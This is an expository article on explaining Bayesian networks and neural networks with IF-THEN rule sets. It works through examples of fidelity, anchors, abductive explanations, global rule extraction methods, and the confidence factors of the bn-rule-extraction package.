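# Explaining Bayesian Networks and Neural Networks with Global Rules

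## Rules, Bayesian networks and neural networks

A machine-learning model turns information about a case into an answer. For instance, it might use a patient's age, blood pressure and habits to classify them as "high risk" or "low risk". People who must check or rely on such a model often want a list of IF-THEN rules that describes its whole behaviour, not just one decision. Some models work by such rules, so the list is the model itself. A Bayesian network instead stores tables of probabilities, and a neural network stores numerical weights. For these two kinds of model, a list of rules can at best show which outputs go with which inputs, and one can measure how well it does so. The steps by which the model reaches those outputs may look nothing like the rules.

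### Rules, lists and trees

A rule is a statement of the form IF conditions THEN conclusion. The conditions are the antecedent and the conclusion is the consequent. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, in *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of symbolic methods for explaining neural networks, give a toy example:

IF (age > 60) AND (smoker = yes) THEN risk = high

The antecedent joins two tests, which *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) calls predicates, and the consequent is a single outcome. The rule means that the consequent holds whenever the antecedent is true of a patient. It doesn't apply to a 50-year-old smoker.

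A rule set is a collection of rules that together are meant to explain one model. In an unordered set, each rule applies independently, so the order of the rules doesn't matter. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe the usual version for yes-or-no questions, in which a case counts as positive if it satisfies at least one rule and negative otherwise.

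An ordered list works differently. As *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) defines it, the answer comes from the first rule whose antecedent is true, and the last line is a default that applies to whatever is left. For example:

1. IF age > 60 AND smoker THEN high
2. ELSE IF exercises daily THEN low
3. ELSE IF smoker THEN high
4. ELSE low

The third line covers only smokers aged 60 or under who do not exercise daily, although read alone it would put every smoker at high risk. Readers therefore have to understand how the rules relate as well as what each one states, which is why *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022) favours unordered sets. It also warns that most methods that claim to learn unordered sets do not really produce them. Simply deleting the ELSEs does not work either, because a 45-year-old smoker who exercises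 daily would then satisfy two rules with opposite consequents.

A decision tree is a third arrangement. It starts from one test, the root, and each answer leads to another test or to a final answer, a leaf. Each path from root to leaf is a rule. Take a tree that first asks whether cholesterol is above 240 and, if so, whether blood pressure is above 140. It has three leaves, and so three rules:

- IF cholesterol > 240 AND blood pressure > 140 THEN high
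- IF cholesterol > 240 AND blood pressure ≤ 140 THEN low
- IF cholesterol ≤ 240 THEN low

Every patient follows exactly one path, so these rules need no order and can never conflict.

### What a Bayesian network computes

A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a cycle. An arrow runs from a parent to a child, and one can read it informally as "causes". Each variable has a conditional probability table, which lists its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. A standard teaching example, which the documentation of the Bayes Net Toolbox (a software package for Matlab) works through in full, has four true-or-false variables:

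| Variable | Parents | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy (C) | none | 0.5 |
| Sprinkler on (S) | Cloudy | 0.1 if cloudy, 0.5 if not |
| Rain (R) | Cloudy | 0.8 if cloudy, 0.2 if not |
| Wet grass (W) | Sprinkler, Rain | 0.99 with both, 0.9 with either one alone, 0 with neither |

Multiplying the right entries gives the probability of any complete state of affairs. This is the factorised joint distribution:

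P(C, S, R, W) = P(W | S, R) × P(R | C) × P(S | C) × P(C)

The probability of a cloudy day with rain, no sprinkler and wet grass is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.324. Stanford CS221's *Bayesian networks* gives the general rule that the joint distribution is the product of one local table per variable. Here, nine numbers determine the probabilities of all sixteen states, while listing those probabilities directly would take fifteen. The saving is small with four variables, but *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks* points out that it grows quickly. For n true-or-false variables, the direct listing grows like 2ⁿ and the factorised form like n × 2ᵏ, where k is the largest number of parents any variable has.

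Using the network means computing P(target | evidence): the probability of some variable given the values of others. The name for this is inference. Suppose someone sees wet grass and wonders about the sprinkler. The states with wet grass have a total probability of 0.6471, and those that also have the sprinkler on add up to 0.2781, so

P(S = true | W = true) = 0.2781 / 0.6471 = 0.4298

The same evidence gives rain a probability of 0.7079, so rain is the more likely cause. This is reasoning from effect to cause, but the network also works in the other direction. For example, if the sprinkler is on and the sky is clear, the grass is wet with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.918.

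Any variable can be the target, and any subset of the others can be the evidence. Each combination of target and evidence is a separate question, and a rule such as "IF the grass is wet THEN it rained" addresses one of them. With four true-or-false variables, there are four possible targets, and each of the other three variables can be true, false or unobserved, which makes 4 × 27 = 108 questions. One of these is void because its evidence is impossible (wet grass with neither rain nor sprinkler). With twenty variables, the count exceeds 23 billion.

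### What a neural network computes

A neural network classifier only predicts the class of a given input. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write such a model as a function f from a set of possible inputs to a set of possible outputs, where numbers called parameters determine which function it is. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the network's errors on examples. After training they are fixed, so the same input always yields the same scores for the classes.

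A feedforward neural network consists of layers of units, and the last layer outputs the prediction. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) describes how each unit computes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer and applies a nonlinear function to it. A common choice is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

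A network small enough to follow by hand can predict whether a staircase lamp is on. Two switches control the lamp, and it lights when exactly one of them is up. Let a and b be 1 for "up" and 0 for "down". Two middle units and one output are enough:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

score = h₁ − 2h₂, with the answer "on" if the score is above 0.5

The score is 0 with both switches down, 1 with one up, and 2 − 2 = 0 with both up, so the network answers "on" only when exactly one switch is up. Two rules and a default reproduce this behaviour perfectly: IF a is up AND b is down THEN on; IF a is down AND b is up THEN on; otherwise off. But the rules don't describe how the network computes its output. Both middle units use only the sum a + b, so the two situations that the rules separate are identical inside the network, and nothing in it corresponds to either rule.

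### Why each is hard to read

According to Stanford CS221, the parts of a Bayesian network have names because people often build these networks by hand from prior knowledge, and the variables are more interpretable than the hidden units of a neural network. Anyone can look up a single probability in the network's tables, such as the chance of rain under a cloudy sky, but the combined effect of the tables is harder to understand.

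In the sprinkler network, no arrow joins rain and sprinkler. If an observer knows that the sky is cloudy, learning that it is raining leaves the sprinkler's probability at 0.1. If the observer also sees that the grass is wet, the sprinkler's probability rises to 0.130, and learning of rain then lowers it to 0.109, because rain already accounts for the wet grass. When the sky is unobserved, the drop is much larger, from 0.4298 to 0.1945. No single table contains any of these effects. Hennessy, Bugarín and Reiter (2020), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language*, single out this switching on and off of dependencies as a difficulty peculiar to Bayesian networks. They add that evidence about a child variable affects its parents, against the direction of the arrows, and that average users may not be able to interpret even the tables, since people are poor at reasoning with conditional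 probabilities. The reasoning is already subtle with four variables, and chains of influence in a working network can be far longer.

A neural network is hard to read for a different reason. Its inputs and outputs have names, but nobody assigns meanings to the units between them. Barez and colleagues note that people specify how the network learns, but not what it learns. Watching which inputs make a unit respond sometimes reveals a meaning, but often a single unit responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human observer. Stan and colleagues name two further obstacles. The network's knowledge is spread over many parameters instead of a small number of explicit rules, and each layer transforms the results of the previous one, so a small local change can interact with others in complex ways. A reader can work out the lamp network with a minute's arithmetic only because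 it has just two middle units.

Rules can describe the combined effect of a Bayesian network's parts, which a reader already understands individually. Rules for a neural network usually relate its named inputs to its named outputs without describing the hidden layers between them.

### Fidelity and accuracy

A surrogate is a simpler model that someone trains or builds to reproduce another model's outputs. A rule set can serve as one if it yields an answer for every input, as the lamp rules do. The obvious test, which *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes as a common one, is to compare the surrogate's outputs with the original's. Let f(x) be the model's output for input x, g(x) the output of the rules, and y the true answer. Over n cases,

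fidelity of the rules = (number of cases with g(x) = f(x)) / n

accuracy of the rules = (number of cases with g(x) = y) / n

accuracy of the model = (number of cases with f(x) = y) / n

El Mekkaoui and colleagues make the same distinction, with accuracy comparing the rules with the true targets and fidelity comparing them with the network's predictions. An invented example with ten patients shows how the two can differ. It uses the rule quoted earlier, high risk for smokers over 60, and assigns low risk to everyone else.

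| Patient | Age | Smoker | Network | Rule | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | yes | high | high | high |
| 2 | 66 | yes | high | high | high |
| 3 | 63 | yes | high | high | low |
| 4 | 68 | no | low | low | low |
| 5 | 74 | no | low | low | high |
| 6 | 58 | yes | high | low | high |
| 7 | 45 | yes | low | low | low |
| 8 | 52 | no | low | low | low |
| 9 | 39 | no | low | low | low |
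| 10 | 30 | yes | low | low | low |

The rule and the network differ only on patient 6, so fidelity is 9/10. The network is wrong about patients 3 and 5, so its accuracy is 8/10. The rule is wrong about those two patients and patient 6, so its accuracy is 7/10. Because the rule is meant to describe the network, it should reproduce the network's mistakes. A rule set that gave the true answer for all ten patients would have perfect accuracy but a fidelity of only 8/10, and it would not reveal the two errors that someone checking the network most needs to find.

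High fidelity keeps the accuracy of the rules close to that of the model. If the two agree on 90% of cases, their accuracies differ by at most ten percentage points. But similar accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity. Two classifiers that are each right about eight patients in ten may agree on only six if their mistakes fall on different patients.

Measured fidelity also depends on which inputs one counts, and how often. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), which covers surrogates fitted around a single input, therefore defines fidelity as agreement under a specified distribution of inputs. When outputs are probabilities, it uses the average squared difference between surrogate and model instead of the count of matches, so smaller is better.

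A Bayesian network requires even more choices in advance: the target, the evidence, and how to turn a probability into an answer. Suppose the target is rain and the network's answer is the more probable value. Take two rules: IF the grass is wet THEN it rained; IF the grass is dry THEN it did not. With the state of the grass as the only evidence, the network gives rain a probability of 0.71 when the grass is wet and 0.12 when it is dry. The rules match the network's answer in both cases, so their fidelity is 1. Adding the sprinkler to the evidence gives four combinations. When the grass is wet and the sprinkler is on, the probability of rain is only 0.32, so the network's answer is "no rain" and the first rule gives a different answer. The rules still match on the other three combinations. Fidelity is therefore 0.75 if the four combinations count equally, and 0.72 if they are weighted by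 how often they occur according to the network.

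## Global and local explanations

In the last example, the wet-grass rules had a fidelity of 1 over one set of inputs and 0.75 over another. Anyone who offers rules as an explanation of a model must therefore also name the inputs for which they are meant to hold. This choice separates global explanations from local ones. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, define both with the same two conditions. Let f be the model and A a set of inputs. A simpler model T, such as a rule set, explains f on A if

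- T reproduces f on A almost as well as any candidate of its type can, and
- T is simple enough, for example because it has few rules.

The explanation is global if A contains every input that matters for the task, such as all the patients a clinic might see. It is local if A contains only the inputs within a chosen distance of one input x. The form of the explanation doesn't matter, so a list of rules can be local and a single formula can be global. Users still need to know the fidelity of T, because the first condition only compares T with other candidates, and a poor fit can meet it if every other candidate fits worse.

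### A linear fit around one input

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is a popular way to explain a single output. As Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) describe it in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, LIME makes many randomly altered copies of the input x and collects the model's output for each. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to x, then fits a simple model g to the outputs. Usually g is a weighted sum of the features. Formally, LIME picks the g that minimises

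L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where L is the error of g, πₓ is the weighting by closeness, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The result is a list of weights, one per feature. It can change when LIME draws different random copies, and a weighted sum may fit badly where the model's behaviour is not close to linear.

LIME also does not specify which other inputs its weights apply to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of a network that classifies film reviews. For "This movie is not bad", LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight. A reader might wrongly assume that "not" also has a positive effect in a review that contains "not good".

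### A local rule with a stated range

Ribeiro and colleagues, who also created LIME, proposed a rule instead. An anchor is a rule that x satisfies and that almost always goes with the same output. For the film review, it is: IF the text contains "not" AND "bad" THEN positive. Two numbers describe an anchor A. Let z be an input drawn at random from a chosen distribution:

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A)

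coverage(A) = P(z satisfies A)

The ten patients from the fidelity example show the trade-off between precision and coverage. The network predicted "high" only for patients 1, 2, 3 and 6. To explain the prediction for patient 6, a 58-year-old smoker, one might try the rule IF smoker THEN high. Six patients smoke and the network predicted "high" for four of them, so the rule has a precision of 0.67 and a coverage of 0.6. Adding the condition age > 50 leaves only patients 1, 2, 3 and 6, which raises precision to 1 and lowers coverage to 0.4.

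The search for an anchor starts from an empty rule, which applies to everything, and adds one condition at a time. It estimates precision by running the model on sampled inputs, keeps the ten most precise candidates, and extends them. *MAnchors* (2025), which presents a faster version, formally defines the goal as finding the rule with the greatest coverage among those that the input x satisfies and whose precision reaches a threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) reports that, for text, the default software instead looks for the shortest anchor, since short rules tend to cover more.

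Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three datasets with three types of model. The anchors' average precision on unseen cases was between 93% and 99.7%, compared with 66% to 81% for LIME's weights when applied to every case regardless of distance. But the anchors' average coverage was only 1% to 29%. They also asked 26 students to predict a model's outputs on new cases, with "I don't know" as an option. On an income dataset, students who had seen one anchor answered 43% of the cases and got all of those right. After one LIME explanation, they answered 89% and got 68% of those right. After two anchors, they answered 62% and got 87% of those right, slightly below the 90% for two LIME explanations.

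Anchors work worst near the point where the model's answer changes. For one person whom the income model barely placed above $50,000, the anchor needed nine conditions, including country, race, marital status and occupation. Such a rule is precise but applies to hardly anyone else.

### Features that fix the output

Unlike an anchor, an abductive explanation allows no exceptions. It is a set of features of x whose values guarantee the output whatever values the other features take, and removing any feature from the set would break this guarantee.

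An example classifier outputs "high" for smokers over 60 and "low" for everyone else. For a 74-year-old non-smoker, not smoking is enough to guarantee "low", so the abductive explanation contains only that feature. For a 71-year-old smoker, the output "high" depends on both age and smoking. The output for a 45-year-old non-smoker has two abductive explanations, because being 60 or under and not smoking are each sufficient for "low".

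Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, define the global counterpart as a set of features whose values determine the output for every input. In the example, this set must contain both age and smoking. They prove that there is always exactly one global set from which no feature can be removed, while a single input can have exponentially many such local sets. Two different local explanations of the same output may therefore both be correct.

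Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient set is harder locally than globally for decision trees and neural networks, but harder globally for linear models.

The guarantee tends to make abductive explanations long. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) note that people can handle only about four or five interacting variables, and they replace the guarantee with a probability. For an input x, the local relevance of a set of features is the probability that a random input with the same values as x on those features gets the same output. Global relevance is the average local relevance over all inputs. Suppose half the patients are over 60, half smoke, and the two are independent. For anyone aged 60 or under, age alone has a local relevance of 1. For anyone older it is 0.5, because the output then depends on smoking and half of that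 group smokes. The global relevance of age is therefore 0.75, and that of age and smoking together is 1. This measure identifies which features matter, but not the rules that connect their values to outputs.

### Borderline cases

Suppose someone explains the network's output of "low" for patient 8 with the rule IF non-smoker THEN low. The rule applies to four of the ten patients, and the network outputs "low" for all four, so precision is 1 and coverage is 40%. These patients range in age from 39 to 74, so they are hardly a close neighbourhood of patient 8. The rule is still only a local explanation of the network, because it gives no output for the six smokers. It would be a global explanation of a model used only on non-smokers.

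The meaning of coverage also depends on where the inputs come from. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues draw inputs from a real dataset, so a coverage of 40% means 40% of actual cases. For text, they generate variants of the sentence being explained, and 40% of those variants may be a tiny share of all reviews.

Conversely, when one rule in a global rule set determines the output for a given person, that rule can serve as a local explanation. In an ordered list, however, the reader must add that the person did not meet the conditions of the earlier lines. For a 45-year-old smoker who does not exercise daily, the third line of the earlier four-line list therefore has three conditions: not over 60, no daily exercise, and smoker. Age is irrelevant, since an older smoker would get "high" from the first line. The abductive explanation contains only smoking and the lack of daily exercise,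 so it is shorter than the path through the list.

A global rule set can also match a network in most cases but fail to explain its prediction for a particular person. The rule set here has 90% fidelity, but its rule for smokers over 60 differed from the network in one case, patient 6. The network predicted "high" for this patient, while the rule gives "low", so the rule cannot explain the network's prediction.

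### Why a pile of local rules is not a global explanation

One could try to explain the whole network by collecting local rules. Each rule below has a precision of 1 over the ten patients, and together the rules cover all ten.

| Rule | Written to explain | Also covers |
|---|---|---|
| IF age > 60 AND smoker THEN high | patient 1 | patients 2, 3 |
| IF non-smoker THEN low | patient 8 | patients 4, 5, 9 |
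| IF age ≤ 50 THEN low | patient 7 | patients 9, 10 |
| IF age ≤ 40 THEN low | patient 10 | patient 9 |
| IF age is 55 to 60 THEN high | patient 6 | nobody |

A new patient who is 53 and smokes satisfies none of the rules, so the rules leave a gap. Another, a 57-year-old non-smoker, satisfies both the second and the last, which have opposite consequents. The fourth rule is redundant, because everyone aged 40 or under is also 50 or under.

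The average quality of the individual rules does not show any of this. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) defines "global sufficiency" as the average precision of the anchors that a method gives for different inputs. That average is a perfect 1 on the ten patients, but it would also be 1 for ten rules that each restated one patient's complete record.

Ribeiro and colleagues consider conflicts between anchors unlikely, and suggest a higher precision threshold if they occur. Rules from other methods do conflict. In *LogicXGNN*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined rules from an earlier method, GLGExplainer, for a network that classifies molecules by whether they cause mutations. One class's pattern was part of the other's, so a molecule with the larger pattern satisfied the rules for both classes. They counted these molecules as errors, along with those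 that matched no rule, and found that GLGExplainer's fidelity was only 39%.

### Building global rules by selection

The simplest remedy for redundancy is to keep only some of the local rules. Ribeiro and colleagues pick a fixed number of anchors, each time adding the one that covers the most cases not already covered. For a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be rearrested, an average anchor covered 4.8% of cases, while ten selected anchors together covered only about half. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) uses a similar greedy search for image classifiers, but aims to cover predictions on the entire dataset.

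FidexGlo is also designed for full coverage. Bologna, Boutay and colleagues introduced it in *Fidex*, along with a local method, also called Fidex, that builds a rule for one training case. Fidex works on models whose outputs can change only at known thresholds of each input, such as age 60. At each step it adds the threshold condition that most improves the rule's agreement with the model, stopping when agreement reaches a target, normally 100%, or when it reaches its step limit. FidexGlo repeats this for every training case, then ranks the rules by how many cases they cover and accepts them from the top until every training case has a rule.

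On a breast cancer dataset with 683 cases, this left an average of 15.5 rules for a group of neural networks, with 2.2 conditions each and 99.6% fidelity on test cases. On a dataset of 4,601 spam and non-spam emails, it left 289 rules with 2.5 conditions each. The same team's older method, which builds a tree and prunes it, produced only 90 rules but averaged 5.5 conditions per rule. Both methods had about 99% fidelity on the emails.

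Images are harder to explain with global rules. *Fidex and FidexGlo* (2025) applies the method to networks that recognise digits, facial expressions and cracks in buildings. Explaining the crack network took about 1,100 rules with 14 conditions each, and every condition concerned the brightness of a single pixel. Fidelity was over 99%, but few people would read the whole list. One example run in the paper took about thirteen hours on 128 processors.

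Rules that cover every training case may not cover every new one. When no rule applies to a new case, the paper suggests running Fidex on it. When rules for different classes apply, FidexGlo keeps those that match the model's prediction. Both steps need the original model. Resolving conflicts this way always produces agreement with the model, so that agreement is not evidence that the rules match the model.

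### Building global rules by merging or relearning

Other methods change the local rules instead of choosing among them. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) takes rules from several explanation methods, weights them by coverage, precision and simplicity, and merges overlapping conditions. GloVE, from *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025), uses a graph of the concepts in local rules to join them.

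AXSGC goes further and learns new rules from abductive explanations. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) presents AXSGC for a simple type of graph neural network, which takes connected items as input. Cora, one of the study's datasets, consists of 2,708 papers connected by citations. Each paper's features record which of 1,433 words it contains. To classify a paper, the model combines its words with those of papers up to two citations away, adds up fixed weights for each of seven classes, and picks the class with the highest total.

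Because the totals are simple sums, AXSGC can compute the worst case exactly. Suppose three words contribute +5, +2 and −3 to the lead of the chosen class over its only rival, so the lead is 4. If the +2 word might be missing, the lead could fall to 2, so this word is unnecessary. The −3 word is also unnecessary, since removing it would only increase the lead. If the +5 word might be missing as well, the lead could fall to −3, so this word must stay, and it alone forms the abductive explanation. AXSGC checks all the words this way, for every paper and every rival class. The guarantee covers only the removal of words that are present, so adding new words could still change the class.

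These explanations are often too long to read, averaging 67 entries on Cora and 629 on PubMed, another citation dataset. To combine them, AXSGC ignores which neighbouring paper a word came from and keeps only how many citations away that paper is. A typical condition is that a paper's abductive explanation includes a certain word from some paper one citation away. AXSGC then trains a decision tree on these conditions to predict the class the model assigns, and each path through the tree becomes a global rule.

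Cavalcante and Rocha compared the result with LogicXGNN, Geng and colleagues' method. LogicXGNN describes each item by the shape of its neighbourhood and by which of the network's internal values exceed certain thresholds. It also learns rules with a decision tree and then translates the rules' conditions into input features. Both trees had a maximum depth of 12.

| Dataset | AXSGC fidelity | AXSGC rules | LogicXGNN fidelity | LogicXGNN rules |
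|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes (synthetic) | 100% | 6 | 100% | 4 |
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

AXSGC's rules also have wider coverage. Its ten broadest rules apply to 80% of the papers in Cora, against 35% for LogicXGNN.

The comparison favours AXSGC in two ways. Geng and colleagues built LogicXGNN mainly to classify whole graphs, such as molecules, and only sketched how to classify single items within a graph. More importantly, AXSGC's conditions refer to a paper's own abductive explanation, and computing that explanation requires the model's weights and the class it predicted. The tree therefore predicts the model's output from information that depends on that output. Someone who has only the rules and the text of the papers cannot check whether a rule applies.

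The global rules also lose the guarantee that the local explanations provide. The full set of words in a paper's abductive explanation guarantees its class even if any of the other words are removed. A global rule tests only some of those words, about eight conditions on average for Cora, and ignores which papers they came from. The model can therefore assign different classes to two papers that pass the same tests. Cavalcante and Rocha acknowledge that the global rules "carry no explicit sufficiency certificate". The evidence for the rules is their measured fidelity, which on Cora means that they give the wrong class for about one test paper in eleven.

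### Contesting a decision and auditing a model

A person who contests a decision needs an explanation that is correct for their own case. Koriche and Bounia describe a loan applicant with little debt who is refused because their income is below the model's threshold. Income alone is enough to explain the refusal, although the model's decisions generally depend on both income and debt. A global rule set would have to include both, and it might still be wrong about this applicant.

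Sufficient conditions do not always show what a person could change. For the 71-year-old smoker, the abductive explanation lists age and smoking, but changing only "smoker" to "non-smoker" would change the answer to "low". Bassan and colleagues call a set of features that can change the output a contrastive reason. For someone who wants a different decision, a contrastive reason may be the more useful local explanation.

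An auditor looks for patterns across many decisions, which a single explanation can only suggest. In the rearrest model, Ribeiro and colleagues found an anchor that predicted rearrest for unmarried black men with one to five prior offences whose crime was not against property. They concluded that the model would be unfair if used for bail decisions, because race and gender featured prominently in the anchors. This anchor is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show how the model treats white men who meet the other conditions, or how many decisions depend on race. To find out, the auditor needs rules or tests that cover both groups. Even a global rule set with high fidelity may miss the pattern if it affects few people, because leaving out a group that makes up 1% of cases lowers fidelity by at most one percentage point.

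## Rules read from a Bayesian network's probability tables

Global rules for a Bayesian network can be read directly from its conditional probability tables, without first collecting local rules. Each row of a table has roughly the form of a rule. For example, the row that gives rain a probability of 0.8 under a cloudy sky becomes "IF cloudy THEN rain". Alexander Hayes wrote a small Python package, bn-rule-extraction, that rewrites a whole network this way. The package's home page, *bn-rule-extraction*, gives the familiar motivation that a network's arrows and probabilities are easier to interpret separately than together. The method comes from Bayesian Rule Learning, a system for predicting disease that Gopalakrishnan, Lustgarten and colleagues introduced in *Bayesian rule learning for biomedical data mining* (2010).

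### From table rows to rules

The package needs a fitted network, meaning one that already has its arrows and probabilities. Hayes describes the procedure in *Extracting Interpretable Rules from Bayesian Networks in Python*. For every variable that has parents, it amounts to four steps:

1. Take each combination of the parents' values as an antecedent.
2. Write one rule for each value that the variable could have.
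3. Attach a confidence factor to each rule.
4. Among rules with the same antecedent, keep the one with the highest factor and drop the rest.

Only the likeliest value therefore survives for each combination. Variables without parents get no rules, and the package simply prints their probabilities.

For a rule with antecedent X and consequent T, the confidence factor is

P(T | X) / P(not T | X)

A factor of 4 means T is four times as likely to hold as not, which is a probability of 4/5. A factor of 1 means the chances are even.

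Hayes's smallest example has two variables, X and T, with an arrow from X to T. Each is either 0 or 1, and X is 0 with probability 0.7. The tables give four possible rules:

| Rule | Probability of consequent | Confidence factor | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF X = 0 THEN T = 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 | no |
| IF X = 0 THEN T = 1 | 0.8 | 4 | yes |
| IF X = 1 THEN T = 0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | yes |
| IF X = 1 THEN T = 1 | 0.4 | 0.67 | no |

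Both surviving rules pair a value of X with the other value of T, so Hayes sums up the network as "T is the opposite of X", which he calls a lossy description. The pruning loses no information here, because a reader can recover 0.8 and 0.6 from the factors and derive the dropped rules from them. The loss comes from the one-line summary, which would be the same if T were the opposite of X in 51% or 100% of cases instead of the actual 74% (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6).

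The line does not always hold in reverse, from T to X, although it looks as if it does. It barely holds in this network, where X is 1 with probability 0.56 when T is 0. If X were 0 in 90% of cases instead of 70%, the two rules and their factors would stay the same, but X would be 0 in three quarters of the cases where T is 0.

### Odds, not a likelihood ratio

Hayes calls the confidence factor a likelihood ratio. The label goes back to the 2010 paper, which the package's documentation, *Rule Extraction from Bayesian Networks* (hayesall, 2020), quotes on this point. It is the wrong name. A likelihood ratio compares how probable the same evidence is under two hypotheses, P(X | T) / P(X | not T). The confidence factor compares two outcomes given the same evidence, so it is the odds of the consequent given the antecedent. Bayes' rule connects them:

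confidence factor = likelihood ratio × P(T) / P(not T)

In the two-variable example, T is 1 in 68% of cases, so the odds of T = 1 are 2.1 before X is known. Learning that X = 0 raises them to 4, a likelihood ratio of 1.9. Learning that X = 1 raises the odds of T = 0 from 0.47 to 1.5, a likelihood ratio of 3.2. X = 1 is therefore the stronger evidence, although its rule has the smaller factor, so a reader who mistakes the factors for likelihood ratios will rank the two rules in the wrong order.

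*Learning Parsimonious Classification Rules from Gene Expression Data Using Bayesian Networks* (Lustgarten, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2017), a later paper from the same research group, uses the accurate name, "posterior odds". The abbreviation CF adds to the confusion because it also stands for the "certainty factor" of older rule-based expert systems, a different quantity that *Channels' Confirmation and Predictions' Confirmation* describes as incompatible with standard probability theory.

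### Fourteen days of tennis

Hayes's main illustration uses a toy dataset from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*. It records the weather on 14 days and whether people played tennis, which they did on nine of them. Hayes first made tennis the parent of every weather variable, and the package printed five rules:

| Rule | Confidence factor |
|---|---|
| IF no tennis THEN outlook is sunny | 1.5 |
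| IF no tennis THEN humidity is high | 4 |
| IF tennis THEN humidity is normal | 2 |
| IF no tennis THEN wind is strong | 1.5 |
| IF tennis THEN wind is weak | 2 |

The list has no rules for temperature or for the outlook on tennis days. Hayes's printed lists include only rules with factors of at least 1, and a variable with three values may have no rule with a factor that high. Of the nine tennis days, four were overcast, three rainy and two sunny, so even the most likely outlook, overcast, has odds of only 4 to 5, or 0.8.

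Pruning also loses information about variables with three values. A reader can work out from the first rule that 60% of days without tennis were sunny, but not that the other 40% were all rainy. Nothing in the list indicates that people played on every overcast day, which is perhaps the most useful fact in the dataset.

The fact appears at once under another structure. While looking for the network that best predicted each day from the other 13, Hayes came across one in which outlook and wind are the parents of tennis. This table adds the number of days behind each rule, which the package doesn't print:

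| Rule | Confidence factor | Days with tennis | Days without |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF overcast AND strong wind THEN tennis | infinite | 2 | 0 |
| IF overcast AND weak wind THEN tennis | infinite | 2 | 0 |
| IF rain AND strong wind THEN no tennis | infinite | 0 | 2 |
| IF rain AND weak wind THEN tennis | infinite | 3 | 0 |
| IF sunny AND strong wind THEN no tennis | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| IF sunny AND strong wind THEN tennis | 1 | 1 | 1 |
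| IF sunny AND weak wind THEN no tennis | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Temperature is also the parent of humidity in this network, which adds three more rules. One of them is IF temperature is hot THEN humidity is high, with a factor of 3.

Tennis was always in the antecedent under the first structure and is now always in the consequent, because the rules run from parent to child. Reversing an arrow also changes the factors. In a third network, where humidity is a parent of tennis, the package printed IF humidity is high THEN no tennis, with a factor of 1.33. The reverse rule in the first list has a factor of 4. Both factors are based on the same four days, which are four of the five days without tennis but only four of the seven humid days.

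Both arrow directions fit these two variables equally well. An arrow from tennis to humidity gives a humid day without tennis a probability of 5/14 × 4/5, and the opposite arrow gives it 7/14 × 4/7. Both equal 4/14. The person or program that chooses the arrows also determines which variables the rules predict, and from which others.

### Ties and infinite factors

The two rules for sunny, windy days have the same antecedent and opposite consequents. The data contain one such day with tennis and one without, so both factors are 1 and the package keeps both rules. The four infinite factors belong to rules with no exceptions in the data, which makes the formula divide by zero. Each of these rules rests on only two or three days, so an infinite factor does not mean the rule is certain, and the factor would still be "inf" if many more days supported the rule without exception.

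Hayes suggests that a tie may mark a situation where the outcome is random, and an infinite factor may mark one where it is fixed. He adds that either could instead mean there is too little data. The printed list contains no counts, so a reader can't tell which explanation is right.

Infinite factors also distort comparisons between rules. Lustgarten and colleagues give an example of a rule that was right for 50 cases and wrong for 5. Its factor would be 10, lower than the infinite factor of a rule that was right for two cases and wrong for none. They avoid this by adding one to both counts before dividing, which ranks the better-supported rule higher, with a factor of 51/6 = 8.5 compared with 3/1 = 3.

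Adding one creates a different problem, because an antecedent that no case satisfies gets a factor of 1/1, the same as a real tie. Such antecedents are common. In data on kidney cancer, Lustgarten and colleagues used two genes, with three and four levels of activity, which gave twelve rules. Seven of them matched none of the 606 samples. Each added parent multiplies the number of rules by its number of levels, so ten genes with two levels each would need 1,024 rules.

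In *Data-Driven Quantitative Intrinsic Hazard Criteria*, Furxhi, Bengalli and colleagues (2023) extracted rules about the toxicity of tiny silver particles and discarded the infinite factors. On the tennis data, discarding these factors would remove the rules for nine of the fourteen days and leave only those for the sunny days.

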